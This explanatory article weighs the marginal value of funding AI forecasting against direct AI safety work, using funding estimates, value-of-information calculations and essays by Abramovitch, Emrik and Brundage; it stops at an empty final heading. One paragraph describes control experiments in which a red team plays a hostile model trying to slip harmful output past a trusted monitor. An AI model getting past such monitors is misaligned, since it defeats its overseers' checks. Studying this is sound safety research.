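# AI forecasting and AI safety research: does more forecasting have diminishing returns, and which does more good at the margin?

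## What is being compared, and how large is each kind of work?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, whether because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. The field was tiny until about 2020 and has grown quickly since. Much of its money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. AI forecasting developed alongside AI safety. Forecasters try to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, what will happen then, and how likely a disaster is. Many of them focus on transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by taking over if misaligned or by doubling the pace of technological progress.

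Forecasting and AI safety work draw on some of the same donors and people. Marcus Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that effective altruist funders should stop paying for forecasting. People who run and fund forecasting projects disagreed in the comments. Some of the disagreement arises because "forecasting" covers at least four activities.

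### Four activities called AI forecasting

A timeline model uses measured trends to estimate AI timelines, meaning when AI will reach a named level of capability. The modeller picks a quantity that has grown steadily, decides what value of it would amount to that capability, and calculates when the trend will reach that value. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems can now finish tasks that take a person one working day, that this length doubles every four months, and that the modeller cares about tasks that take a working month, or 20 days. Twenty-fold growth takes a little over four doublings, so the answer is about 17 months. A serious model replaces each of these numbers with a range, because growth may speed up or slow down and the threshold may be wrong, and so produces a probability distribution over dates.

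Scenarios instead present a forecast as a story. *AI 2027*, which a small group called the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a fictional AI company as it automates its own research, and describes how governments and rivals respond. A scenario makes the links between events explicit, so readers can point out which ones look weak, even though nobody expects every event to happen as written.

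In judgmental forecasting, people give probabilities on precisely worded questions, and an organiser pools the answers and later scores them. Open Philanthropy's page *Forecasting* credited the psychologist Philip Tetlock with showing that selecting good forecasters, training them and combining their answers can make forecasts more accurate. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 70% scores 0.09 and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus runs a forecasting platform and tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, collects forecasts from experts and from generalists with good records. Prediction markets produce probabilities through trading. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens, a price of 57 cents can be read as a 57%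 chance.

Funding for judgmental forecasting also pays for work other than making forecasts. A commenter on Abramovitch's post who works at the grantmaker Founders Pledge distinguished grants for improving methods, spreading the practice through new platforms, building it into influential institutions, and supporting groups whose forecasts other people use. The commenter doubted that further gains in precision were worth paying for, arguing that no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%.

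People disagree about whether measuring AI capabilities counts as forecasting. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives them tasks that skilled people have also done. It then estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. This describes present systems, and it becomes a forecast when someone extrapolates the trend. One commenter on Abramovitch's post included METR when estimating what AI funders spend on forecasting, but said the reasons for thinking it promising differed from those for mainstream forecasting platforms. Others classify METR as technical safety research. The boundary is also unclear in grant records. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $358,850 for a project on "tripwire" evaluations, which test for capabilities that would call for a response, and recorded the grant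 under AI risk. Abramovitch's complaint is about platforms and tournaments, so it hardly applies to the work people are defending when they cite METR in support of forecasting.

Forecasting here means work whose product is the prediction. It excludes predictions made as part of another job, such as the probabilities that Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) has its grantmakers put on the outcomes of their grants.

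### Object-level work

Object-level work, or direct work, acts on the problem itself. Technical work of this kind includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment research (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage a system could do even if it were misaligned). For example, the laboratory Redwood Research has studied control set-ups in which a weaker model that the developers trust reads a stronger model's output and passes the most suspicious pieces to a person, who decides whether to let them through. A red team then plays the part of a hostile model, and researchers measure how often it gets something harmful past the check.

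Governance work tries to shape the rules and institutions around AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on the subject covered policy, law, international coordination, strategic analysis and technical governance, the engineering that rules depend on, such as ways to verify compliance. For example, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, gave grants to groups that arranged discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Strategic analysis is close to forecasting because an analyst who recommends a policy usually has to assume something about what AI will be able to do and when.

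### The next dollar and the average dollar

The dispute is about marginal value, which is the good that the next hour, person or dollar would do. This can differ greatly from the average value of the work done so far. Each cell in the table below gives an invented figure for the benefit, in arbitrary units, of another million dollars.

| | 1st million | 2nd million | 3rd million | Average so far | 4th million |
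|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 20 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Direct work | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

In this example, forecasting has a much better record than direct work. Its first million perhaps paid for the discovery that AI might arrive decades earlier than most people thought, which led a whole field to change its plans. Yet a donor with one more million would do five times as much good by giving it to direct work. Forecasting's past successes are covered only by the first three columns.

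Conversely, forecasting could have achieved little so far and still deserve the next grant, for instance because a government is about to make a large decision that depends on a question nobody has studied. Abramovitch's demand for tangible results after years of funding is relevant, since poor past returns are some reason to expect poor future ones, but it does not settle whether forecasting deserves the next grant.

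Size matters because the same amount of money expands a small field proportionally more than a large one. If returns diminish in both fields, a much smaller one has more of its best opportunities left, other things equal. But a small field can also run out of useful questions sooner.

### Staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. These totals add up informed guesses for nearly 120 organisations, based on their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, though part of the increase reflects a longer list of organisations.

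These numbers are probably too low. The author tried to count only teams working full time on safety, which gave Anthropic 40 technical staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. One commenter put DeepMind's team above 40. Another noticed that estimates for past years had risen between editions and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher. That inference is weak because the new edition uses each organisation's current staff count for all its past years, which alone inflates the early estimates.

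The number of forecasters among the 1,100 depends on the definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 25 people at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in machine learning, 5 at the AI Futures Project (under "advocacy") and 3 at AI Impacts, known for its survey of AI researchers. Together they make up 3% of the field. Adding METR's 31 people raises the share to about 6%. Counting every evaluator would also add the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (50) and Apollo Research (19), raising it to 12%. The list omits the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, so these figures leave out most judgmental forecasting.

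Abramovitch also guessed that people around effective altruism had put thousands of person-years into forecasting, much of it part-time on Manifold. Abramovitch gave no calculation for this figure, and it covers questions on every subject, including people's personal lives, so it is not sensibly comparable with a count of paid AI safety staff.

### Money for safety and governance

Budgets have grown a lot since that headcount. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Fieldbuilding means training and recruiting people, and supporting the organisations they will join.

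Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Their giving totals about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because several entries are guesses and some money is counted twice, since one funder gives through another. They exclude what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams, and they include some grants that many people would call forecasting.

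A grant commitment can cover more than one year of spending. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 staff at that research institute, or about $317,000 each. At that rate, $1.85 billion would pay for nearly 6,000 people for a year, over five times the 2025 headcount. Multi-year grants and the large amounts of computing power that technical laboratories buy explain some of the gap. Coefficient Giving also reports more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a researcher who leaves forecasting for direct work may be worth more to the field than the salary suggests.

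### Money for forecasting

Four figures for forecasting are in circulation, and no two of them count the same thing.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch | Nearly $100 million in total | Forecasting on all subjects, from effective altruist funders |
| Open Philanthropy | Over $44 million in total | 31 grants under the heading of forecasting, before the change of name |
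| A commenter on Abramovitch's post | About $10 million a year | A guess for AI-related giving, including *AI 2027* and METR |
| Another commenter there | $15.9 million in 2025 | Grants by Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund |

The funder's own running total is less than half of Abramovitch's, partly because it leaves out forecasting grants booked under AI risk. These include Open Philanthropy's grants of $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts at the Forecasting Research Institute and $532,400 to Metaculus for tournaments. If Epoch AI counts as forecasting, they also include the $4.1 million recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. With the tripwire project, these grants add about $6 million and bring the total to roughly $50 million.

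Other funders, later grants and investments in companies such as Manifold could account for the rest. Abramovitch described adding up totals from the funder's spreadsheets but gave no breakdown. Abramovitch also accepted a correction from the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy that had not received the millions attributed to it. The $44 million figure is more reliable. About a quarter of it, $11.25 million, went to platform development at Metaculus, which also hosts questions on many topics other than AI.

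The $15.9 million for 2025 needs a different adjustment. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records $10.08 million, awarded in February 2025 to cover three years. If the commenter's total includes that award, as its date and category suggest, spreading it evenly over the three years reduces the 2025 figure to about $9 million. This is close to the other commenter's guess of $10 million, but the match is a coincidence because the Forecasting Fund supported work outside AI and the guess includes METR. Spending from 2026 will be harder to trace because Coefficient Giving closed the fund on 30 March and now makes its forecasting grants through other funds.

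Commercial prediction markets are far larger than all of this. Abramovitch put their trading volume at around $500 billion a year, much of it on basketball players and the price of bitcoin. That volume is customers' money changing hands, so a donor could not redirect it to safety research.

If the $10 million guess is right, AI forecasting in 2025 received a little under 2% of the total that Manifund's list shows for AI safety. A single technical laboratory, FAR.AI, announced three times as much in new commitments that year in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The guess may already be out of date if Epoch AI counts as forecasting, because Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years. That is about $23 million a year, more than double the guess for all AI forecasting, but little more than 1% of the $1.85 billion expected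 for 2026. Moving all $10 million into direct work in 2025 would have increased funding for that work by about 2%. Whether the field would have gained depends on how much the forecasts influenced the way the other 98% was spent.

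## Where does the value of a forecast come from?

Most of a forecast's value comes from helping people make better decisions about how to spend money or time. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Decision makers in these models want information only because it helps them choose, as Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013) explain in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*.

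The calculation needs the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, the available actions, and the payoff of each action in each state.

### A choice between direct work and capacity building

Suppose a donor must choose between funding direct work now and funding capacity building, which develops the skills, people, organisations or savings that allow more direct work later. The donor thinks timelines have a 40% chance of being short and a 60% chance of being long. The payoffs below are invented, in arbitrary units of good done.

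| | Short timelines (40%) | Long timelines (60%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work now | 10 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Capacity building | 2 | 12 | 8.0 |

The last column is the average payoff weighted by probability, which for direct work is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. If the donor has to choose without learning more, capacity building is slightly better.

Now suppose the donor could find out for certain which state is true before choosing. The donor would pick direct work if timelines are short, for a payoff of 10, and capacity building if they are long, for a payoff of 12. Before hearing the answer, the donor expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 11.2 − 8.0 = 3.2. The general formula is:

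Value of perfect information = Σₛ p(s) × maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in that state. In the first term, the donor sees the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, the donor must pick one action for all states.

We can reach the same number more quickly. If the answer is "long", the donor keeps their original plan and gains nothing from knowing it. If the answer is "short", which happens 40% of the time, the donor switches to direct work and gets 10 instead of 2, a gain of 8. The expected gain is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. No study of this question can be worth more than that to this donor, so 3.2 is the most they should pay for one.

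### A study that may be wrong

Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer with probability q, whichever state is true, so q = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If the donor always follows the study, the average payoff is 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q when timelines are short, and 12q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 6q when they are long. Weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6 gives 4.4 + 6.8q. Subtracting the 8.0 that the donor could get without the study leaves 6.8q − 3.6.

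A study with 80% accuracy is therefore worth 1.84. Below about 53% accuracy, the expression is negative, so the donor would do worse by following the study than by ignoring it. Since the donor can ignore it, a study that inaccurate is worth zero.

The 53% threshold comes from the donor's beliefs. With these payoffs, direct work is better once the probability of short timelines exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The donor starts at 40%. By Bayes' rule, a result of "short" from a study with 52% accuracy raises the donor's probability only to 42%, so the donor still chooses capacity building. The same result from a study with 80% accuracy raises it to 73%.

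The value of a forecast also depends on what its user already believes. A more sceptical donor might face the same payoffs but give short timelines only a 10% chance. If the study with 80% accuracy points to short timelines, this donor's probability rises to 31%, which is still too low to change the choice. The study is therefore worth nothing to the sceptic, though it is worth 1.84 to the first donor. Only a study with more than 87% accuracy could change the sceptic's choice.

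This is also relevant to the Founders Pledge commenter's doubt about paying for ever more precise probabilities. A donor whose estimate moves from 42% to 44% crosses the threshold and changes plans. But at 44%, direct work beats capacity building by only 0.16, or about 2%, because the two options are nearly equal close to the threshold. Correcting a small error usually gains little, even when it changes the decision. The exception is a very large budget, where a 2% gain may be worth more than the study costs.

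### When no answer would change the choice

Suppose direct work yields 14 instead of 6 if timelines are long, with everything else unchanged. Direct work is then the best option whether timelines are short or long. Without a forecast, the donor would choose it and expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 14 = 12.4. A perfect forecast would lead to the same choice and the same expected value, so it has no value. Even if the donor is very unsure about timelines and cares a great deal about them, a forecast has value only if some possible answer would change what the donor does.

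Some critics think AI forecasting is in roughly this position. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (2022) responded to a prize from the Future Fund, a now-defunct philanthropic fund. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities of human-level AI by 2043 and by 2100, and of catastrophe if such AI arrived by 2070. In the comments, the post's author argued that further forecasting is wasteful if someone's estimates already favour direct work and no likely evidence would change that. The post also suggested that the choice between alignment strategies may depend mostly on whether each is technically plausible, and much less on when AI arrives. If so, a researcher choosing a strategy would gain more from testing whether a method works than from a better timeline.

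One commenter replied that information was very valuable to the Future Fund because a high enough probability of catastrophe might lead it to fund almost nothing but AI. The author agreed that such specific considerations would probably outweigh the general argument in most cases. The two views are compatible, since another timeline may be much more useful to a large funder that is still dividing its budget between causes than to somebody who has already committed to alignment research.

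The prize rewarded changes in probability, which are an imperfect guide to value. If a study lowered the first donor's probability from 40% to 10%, the donor would still choose capacity building. Raising it from 40% to 45%, a much smaller change, would alter that choice.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In the worked example, accuracy has no value until it passes 53%, and then each further point is worth the same amount. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984) that, similarly, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value in a wide class of problems. If larger amounts of information are worth something, returns must therefore increase over some range before they can diminish.

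Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem. It measures the quantity of information by a number θ, where θ = 0 means that a study's results are unrelated to the truth. The conditions are:

- there are finitely many states, and finitely many results that the study could produce;
- the probability of each result in each state is a differentiable function of θ at θ = 0, so it does not change abruptly when a little information arrives;
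- there is a best decision rule that chooses the same action for every result when θ = 0, and that approaches this action continuously as θ falls to zero.

Under these conditions, the marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero, because it cannot be positive and the decision maker can keep it from being negative by ignoring the study.

Information is valuable only when the results are related to the truth and the decision maker acts differently on different results. With very little information, both the relationship and the change in action are small, and the gain is roughly their product. Suppose an official who thinks short and long timelines are equally likely sets the share of a programme that will prepare for short ones. The official's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen share and the ideal one, which is 1 if timelines are short and 0 if they are long. A study with accuracy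 (1 + θ)/2 then reduces the expected loss by θ²/4. Perfect accuracy (θ = 1) reduces it by 0.25. An accuracy of 55% (θ = 0.1), a tenth of the way from a coin toss to certainty, reduces it by 0.0025, only a hundredth as much.

The official adjusts the share a little in response to even weak evidence. The donor has only two options, so weak evidence may not change the donor's choice. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that when there are finitely many actions worth considering, each is best over a range of beliefs, so information that leaves the decision maker inside the same range has no value.

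According to Chade and Schlee, Radner and Stiglitz concluded that buyers will not purchase small quantities of information, that demand can jump suddenly as the price falls, and that people will tend to specialise in producing information. Similarly, a funder who spreads a small forecasting budget over ten questions may not change a single decision, whereas spending it all on one question might.

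### When the first study is worth having

Economists disagree about how widely the theorem applies. Stiglitz's later survey, *Contributions of the Economics of Information*, called the theorem's assumptions "natural". Chade and Schlee described their own conditions for the result as strong, but thought increasing returns were hard to rule out in any fairly general model. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a sufficient condition that depends only on how information grows from zero, not on the decision maker's preferences.

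The result can fail when someone is exactly indifferent between two options. A donor who puts the chance of short timelines at 3/7 expects the same payoff from both, so even very weak evidence has some value because it is enough to decide the choice. This violates the third condition, since the best action changes abruptly with any information. Forecasts that take little effort are therefore more useful to people who are close to changing their minds.

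It can also fail when a study has a small chance of finding something conclusive. Suppose a study has a 5% chance of settling the question and otherwise finds nothing. It is worth 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16 to the first donor, and doubling the chance of success would double its value. Chade and Schlee describe a similar case in which a rare result is decisive because it can occur in only one of the states.

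Whitmeyer reaches a more general conclusion by measuring information differently, by how much a study is expected to move beliefs. One example is the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Many studies can contain the same amount of information by such a measure. If the decision maker always gets the most useful study with a given amount of information, returns never increase and the first unit has positive value. The first unit has no value for almost all starting beliefs if the decision maker gets the least useful study instead.

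A study with 80% accuracy was worth nothing to the sceptical donor. By the entropy measure, it contains as much information as a 22% chance of a conclusive answer, which would be worth about 0.18 to the same donor. A funder who wants to influence a sceptic may therefore do better to pay for a small chance of decisive evidence than for a moderately reliable estimate, even if both contain the same amount of information.

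Information can also be measured by counting studies. In *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, Moscarini and Smith (2002) analysed a decision maker who buys independent observations of equal quality before choosing. They noted that a small sample may be worthless because it cannot move beliefs across the threshold. But once the sample is large enough, each further observation adds less than the one before, and its value eventually shrinks roughly exponentially. The table shows what happens if the sceptical donor buys several independent studies, each with 80% accuracy.

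| Number of studies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

One study cannot change this donor's mind, so a critic who looked only at the first would conclude that forecasting is useless. Two studies that agree on "short" can change it. The next three pairs add 0.21, 0.12 and 0.07, so looking only at the last pair would suggest that forecasting has little left to offer. Real AI forecasts often rely on the same data and assumptions, so the later ones would add less than the table suggests, which is one of several reasons why returns might fall quickly in practice.

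When information comes in whole studies, even the first study has value for some decisions. Bikhchandani and Mamer found diminishing returns from the start in several common cases where a decision maker estimates a quantity and loses the square of the error. In one case, the initial uncertainty and the errors in each study both follow a bell curve. If each study is as informative as the decision maker's initial belief, and the expected loss starts at 1, it falls to 1/2 after one study, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three, so the first study is worth three times as much as the second. Squared error does not guarantee diminishing returns, though. Chade and Schlee also give an example with a quadratic payoff in which returns to extra observations keep increasing. A funder cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether AI forecasting has reached diminishing returns. The funder also has to know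 which decisions are open, how close they are to a threshold, and how much the next study could influence the people making them.

### Persuading other people

The donor in these examples already accepts that AI risk is a serious problem, but many people do not. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who replied to *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, argued that forecasting can make the importance of AI safety more apparent to others. A donor who is already 90% sure of short timelines might learn almost nothing from a new forecast, yet still fund it because a government minister who is only 30% sure would act differently after reading it.

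The same formula applies here if it uses the minister's beliefs and options, and the donor's view of how good the results would be. But a funder who wants to persuade has a preferred answer, and a minister has no reason to change course if they know the study would have reported short timelines whatever the evidence. Sempere allowed that forecasting could also lead people to conclude that AI safety is less important than they thought, and a forecast is credible only if it could have supported that conclusion.

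Publishing a forecast also carries a risk that private information does not. A decision maker can ignore a private study that turns out to be useless, but a funder cannot stop others from acting on a published forecast. For example, a forecast that advanced AI is near might lead a government to fund safety work or a company to build AI faster.

### Exposing bad models

The formula takes the list of states and the payoffs as given, but a donor may be wrong about these too. They might overlook a way AI could cause harm or trust a false theory of AI progress. Nuño Sempere's *Building Blocks of Utility Maximization* (2021) describes good decision-making as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, given one's observations and models of the world. Sempere's 2022 reply presents forecasting mainly as a way to improve those models, because assigning probabilities helps forecasters find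 and discard inaccurate models.

Suppose AI progress depends mostly on computing power in one model and mostly on new ideas in another. Both may give a 40% chance of short timelines, so a donor who looks only at that number has no reason to care which model is right. But their predictions about what next year's systems will be able to do may differ. If the forecaster writes down both predictions in advance, the results will be evidence against one of the models, and the forecaster can stop using it for other questions too. The benefit is still better decisions, but the simple calculation omits it because nobody has yet listed the many decisions that would improve. Sempere's own example was a set of nuclear risk estimates from 2022, which Sempere said had affected some decisions.

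Forecasts can also help governments decide which experts to trust. In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute noted that economists have a lot of influence over policy on AI's economic effects, and that some AI researchers think economists badly underestimate those effects. The chief executive argued for recording both groups' predictions now so that governments can later see which held up. Such a record is clearly valuable if the disagreement is large and the outcome arrives before the main policy choices, but it will come too late to help with any spending governments have to commit to first.

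### Making institutions reason more carefully

A forecasting exercise may improve a decision even if nobody uses the final probability. The Founders Pledge commenter investigated a grant that helped an international security think tank start a forecasting practice. Almost everyone the commenter interviewed regarded good forecasts as "something like an incidental side-effect" of the work needed to produce them. To make a forecast, staff have to turn a vague worry into a precise question, break their reasoning into steps, and identify which events would have to come first. Putting numbers on their judgments also shows where they disagree and gives them initial estimates to revise as events unfold.

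Two analysts might both call an AI-enabled cyberattack "a real possibility" and appear to agree until one writes 5% and the other 40%. They then have to explain the difference, and may discover that they had different kinds of attack in mind. A decision maker who never sees either number could still benefit from the clearer advice that follows.

*Why forecasting fails decision makers* goes further and counts structured reasoning as a success if it exposes hidden risks in a policy memo, even when the final advice stays the same. This is harder to reconcile with the value of information, because the exercise did not improve that decision if neither the advice nor the way officials carry it out changes. The claim is more convincing as an argument for making careful reasoning a habit, since it will leave many memos unchanged and correct a serious mistake in a few.

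If the value comes from the process of forecasting, a funder should pay for institutions to make forecasts themselves, because buying a probability from an outside panel would give them the number without the discussion. The funder should also ask whether something cheaper, such as a structured debate or a good editor, would work as well. Forecasts do have the advantage that people can score them later, which makes it harder for an institution to forget its mistakes. There is little evidence so far that the process helps. The interviews were part of a grant investigation, and the commenter did not report a comparison with similar think tanks that did not forecast. A think tank could collect better evidence by writing down its recommendation before each forecasting exercise and recording how often, and how much, it changed afterwards.

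## Why might returns to forecasting fall faster than returns to safety research?

Two essays from 2022 argued that forecasting reaches diminishing returns sooner than direct work does. In July, *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, by Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued that research on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive had already produced much of its potential value. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In November, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, by a writer who goes by Emrik, gave more general reasons to expect the value of forecasting to come early.

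### Checking arguments and generating them

Emrik expected the value of an extra hour spent on a forecasting question to start high and drop quickly as people put more hours into it. The value of an extra hour spent trying to solve part of the alignment problem should fall more slowly, because good lines of research take longer to exhaust.

Emrik linked this to the fact that checking an argument is usually easier than coming up with one. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate programming can read most of the existing surveys, trend analyses and criticisms in a few weeks. A researcher who wants to detect deception in a model can't look up the answer, and might not make the decisive discovery until the third year. But forecasting also involves more than checking arguments. METR, for example, had to collect its measurements before anyone could extrapolate them.

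Emrik also expected direct work to inform forecasts more than forecasts inform direct work. Someone who spends a year on interpretability learns how hard it is, which is evidence about how likely alignment is to succeed, but a year spent estimating that likelihood may produce little that an interpretability researcher can use. In the comments, Emrik described an approach based on this, in which people spend most of their time on the project that looks best and search for alternatives when progress slows or new evidence suggests it is less promising. This is a good way to learn about the chosen project, but not about when AI will arrive or whether a project nobody tried would have been better.

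Emrik admitted having "no theoretical model" for the claim about returns, but suspected that one might exist. Two existing results provide a rough one. Moscarini and Smith found that returns to repeated observations decline roughly exponentially. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued, in *Part 4* of a series on prioritising research, that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits of working on it should often grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves the problem. The value of the next unit of effort then halves each time the total doubles.

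The table compares the two patterns, assuming that the first unit of each kind of work is worth 100 and the second is worth 50.

| Unit of effort | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecasting question (exponential decline) | 100 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| One research problem (logarithmic returns) | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

By the eighth unit, the research is worth about 16 times as much as the forecasting. This supports Emrik if forecasters keep studying the same question for the same decision, but they can also move on to a new question. Cotton-Barratt expected logarithmic returns in any area with many different one-off problems, including research, lobbying and industrial innovation. Forecasting as a whole would fit that description as long as useful new questions keep appearing.

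Some people who replied to Brundage suggested such questions. One commenter thought timelines might be overrated compared with forecasts of AI takeover or of takeoff (how quickly AI would advance once it became very capable), because fewer people had studied those. Another wanted to know what share of the economy AI companies would make up when AGI arrived, and what the public would think of AI by then. A funder who accepts Emrik's argument therefore has good reason to reject another estimate of a familiar date, but much less reason to reject a first estimate of something new.

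By the next day, Emrik had conceded that the details of each case would usually outweigh these arguments. Emrik had left out the case for forecasting, expecting readers to know it already, and said the post's picture of forecasters tended to be "rather strawman-ish".

### Amdahl's law

Emrik also appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a job finishes when one part of it speeds up. If that part takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, then:

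Speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose prioritisation, including forecasting, takes up a tenth of all effort on AI safety, so p = 0.1. Doubling its speed would make the whole effort about 5% faster (1/(0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 1.05). Even if prioritisation took no time, the whole effort would be only about 11% faster (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). Making the other nine-tenths of the work 12.5% faster would achieve the same gain. Emrik compared improving forecasts to buying a powerful graphics card and using it only to run Notepad.

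The law applies only if speeding up one part leaves the output of the others unchanged, but a forecast can change that output. Suppose a field has 10 people working on prioritisation and 90 on direct work, and half of the 90 are pursuing an approach that will fail. If a forecast shows them this and they all switch to an approach that works, the number of people doing useful work doubles from 45 to 90, a gain of 100% compared with the law's limit of 11%.

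Forecasting can multiply the value of other work and still have steeply diminishing returns. Suppose a first forecast raises the share of 90 safety researchers who are on the right approach from 50% to 80%, a second raises it to 95%, and a third to 99%. The first adds 27 people's worth of useful work, the second 13.5 and the third 3.6, and once all 90 have switched, further forecasts add nothing.

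Better forecasts make direct work more valuable, but producing them leaves less effort for it. If f is the share of effort that goes to forecasting and m is the average value of a unit of direct work, the total value is (1 − f) × m. If f is 2%, close to the rough estimate of forecasting's share of AI safety funding in 2025, moving another 1% of total effort into forecasting cuts direct work from 98% to 97%. The move is worthwhile if it raises m by more than about 1%. A forecast that redirects a large funder's budget could easily raise m by that much.

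The formula does not show what is holding the field back. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how AI could speed up research, with the gain depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. Bottlenecks also affect how useful a forecast is. A forecast could make all of researchers' work more useful if they have several workable methods but do not know which threats will come first, but knowing when the threats will arrive will not help much if none of the methods work.

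### Whether the early gains are already made

Brundage's argument depended mostly on what forecasters had already achieved. He thought people had originally studied timelines to make better decisions and to show that AGI was a reasonable thing to discuss. By 2022, he considered the second goal largely met. Surveys showed that AI researchers thought AGI was plausible this century. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had taken it seriously in a book, and government reports mentioned it without dismissing it. Forecasters could still increase confidence, refine definitions, and work out why people gave different dates when surveys worded the question differently. Brundage expected this to be less valuable than the early work.

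One commenter with a similar view thought it had been worth finding out whether the chance of AGI by 2100 was 1% or more than 10%. This person cared far less whether the chance by 2050 was one third or two thirds, because a 10% chance was already enough to make alignment a top priority. Another commenter asked about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027. This case is harder for Brundage's side, because a 23-year difference affects which projects have time to finish, even for someone who already treats alignment as the priority.

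Brundage also thought that slightly more, or slightly better, evidence of the same kind would not persuade people who were still unconvinced in 2022. But a commenter reported that acquaintances outside effective altruism had become much more worried about AI after reading about a detailed timeline model than after reading descriptions of the alignment problem. Both accounts are personal impressions, and both could be right. The acquaintances had not been concerned about AI risk before and may not have seen such a model, whereas Brundage was writing about people who remained unconvinced despite a large amount of evidence.

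Brundage's most concrete evidence came from a forecast that turned out to be correct. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would become much better at producing language and images, because they knew what OpenAI and other organisations were working on. This helped them prepare only a little. People still had to analyse each system's abilities and risks, some of which he thought nobody could have anticipated. They also had to coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had paid no attention to earlier forecasts. He thought more and better forecasts of benchmark results would have made only some of this work easier.

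This is one person's recollection, but the conditions were favourable to forecasting, since the prediction was right and the people who believed it worked at a company building the technology. Brundage's team had to spend time alerting others partly because those people had ignored the forecasts, so more persuasive forecasts might have reduced that work.

Brundage related the episode to David Collingridge's dilemma about governing technology. Governments and companies often act too early, when they know too little about a technology, or too late, when it is difficult to change. Collingridge proposed taking reversible steps and revising them as more information arrives. Supporters of forecasting would prefer to gather more of that information in advance. Brundage partly agreed, but expected that many details of AGI would also be impossible to anticipate.

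He gave other reasons, including that most of the necessary actions would be the same on any reasonable timeline. He could recall few cases in about a decade of AI policy work where greater confidence about timelines would have helped much, though he considered this weak evidence. The things he said would change his mind included several historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline research, and examples of that research strongly supporting other useful work.

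### Brundage's later view

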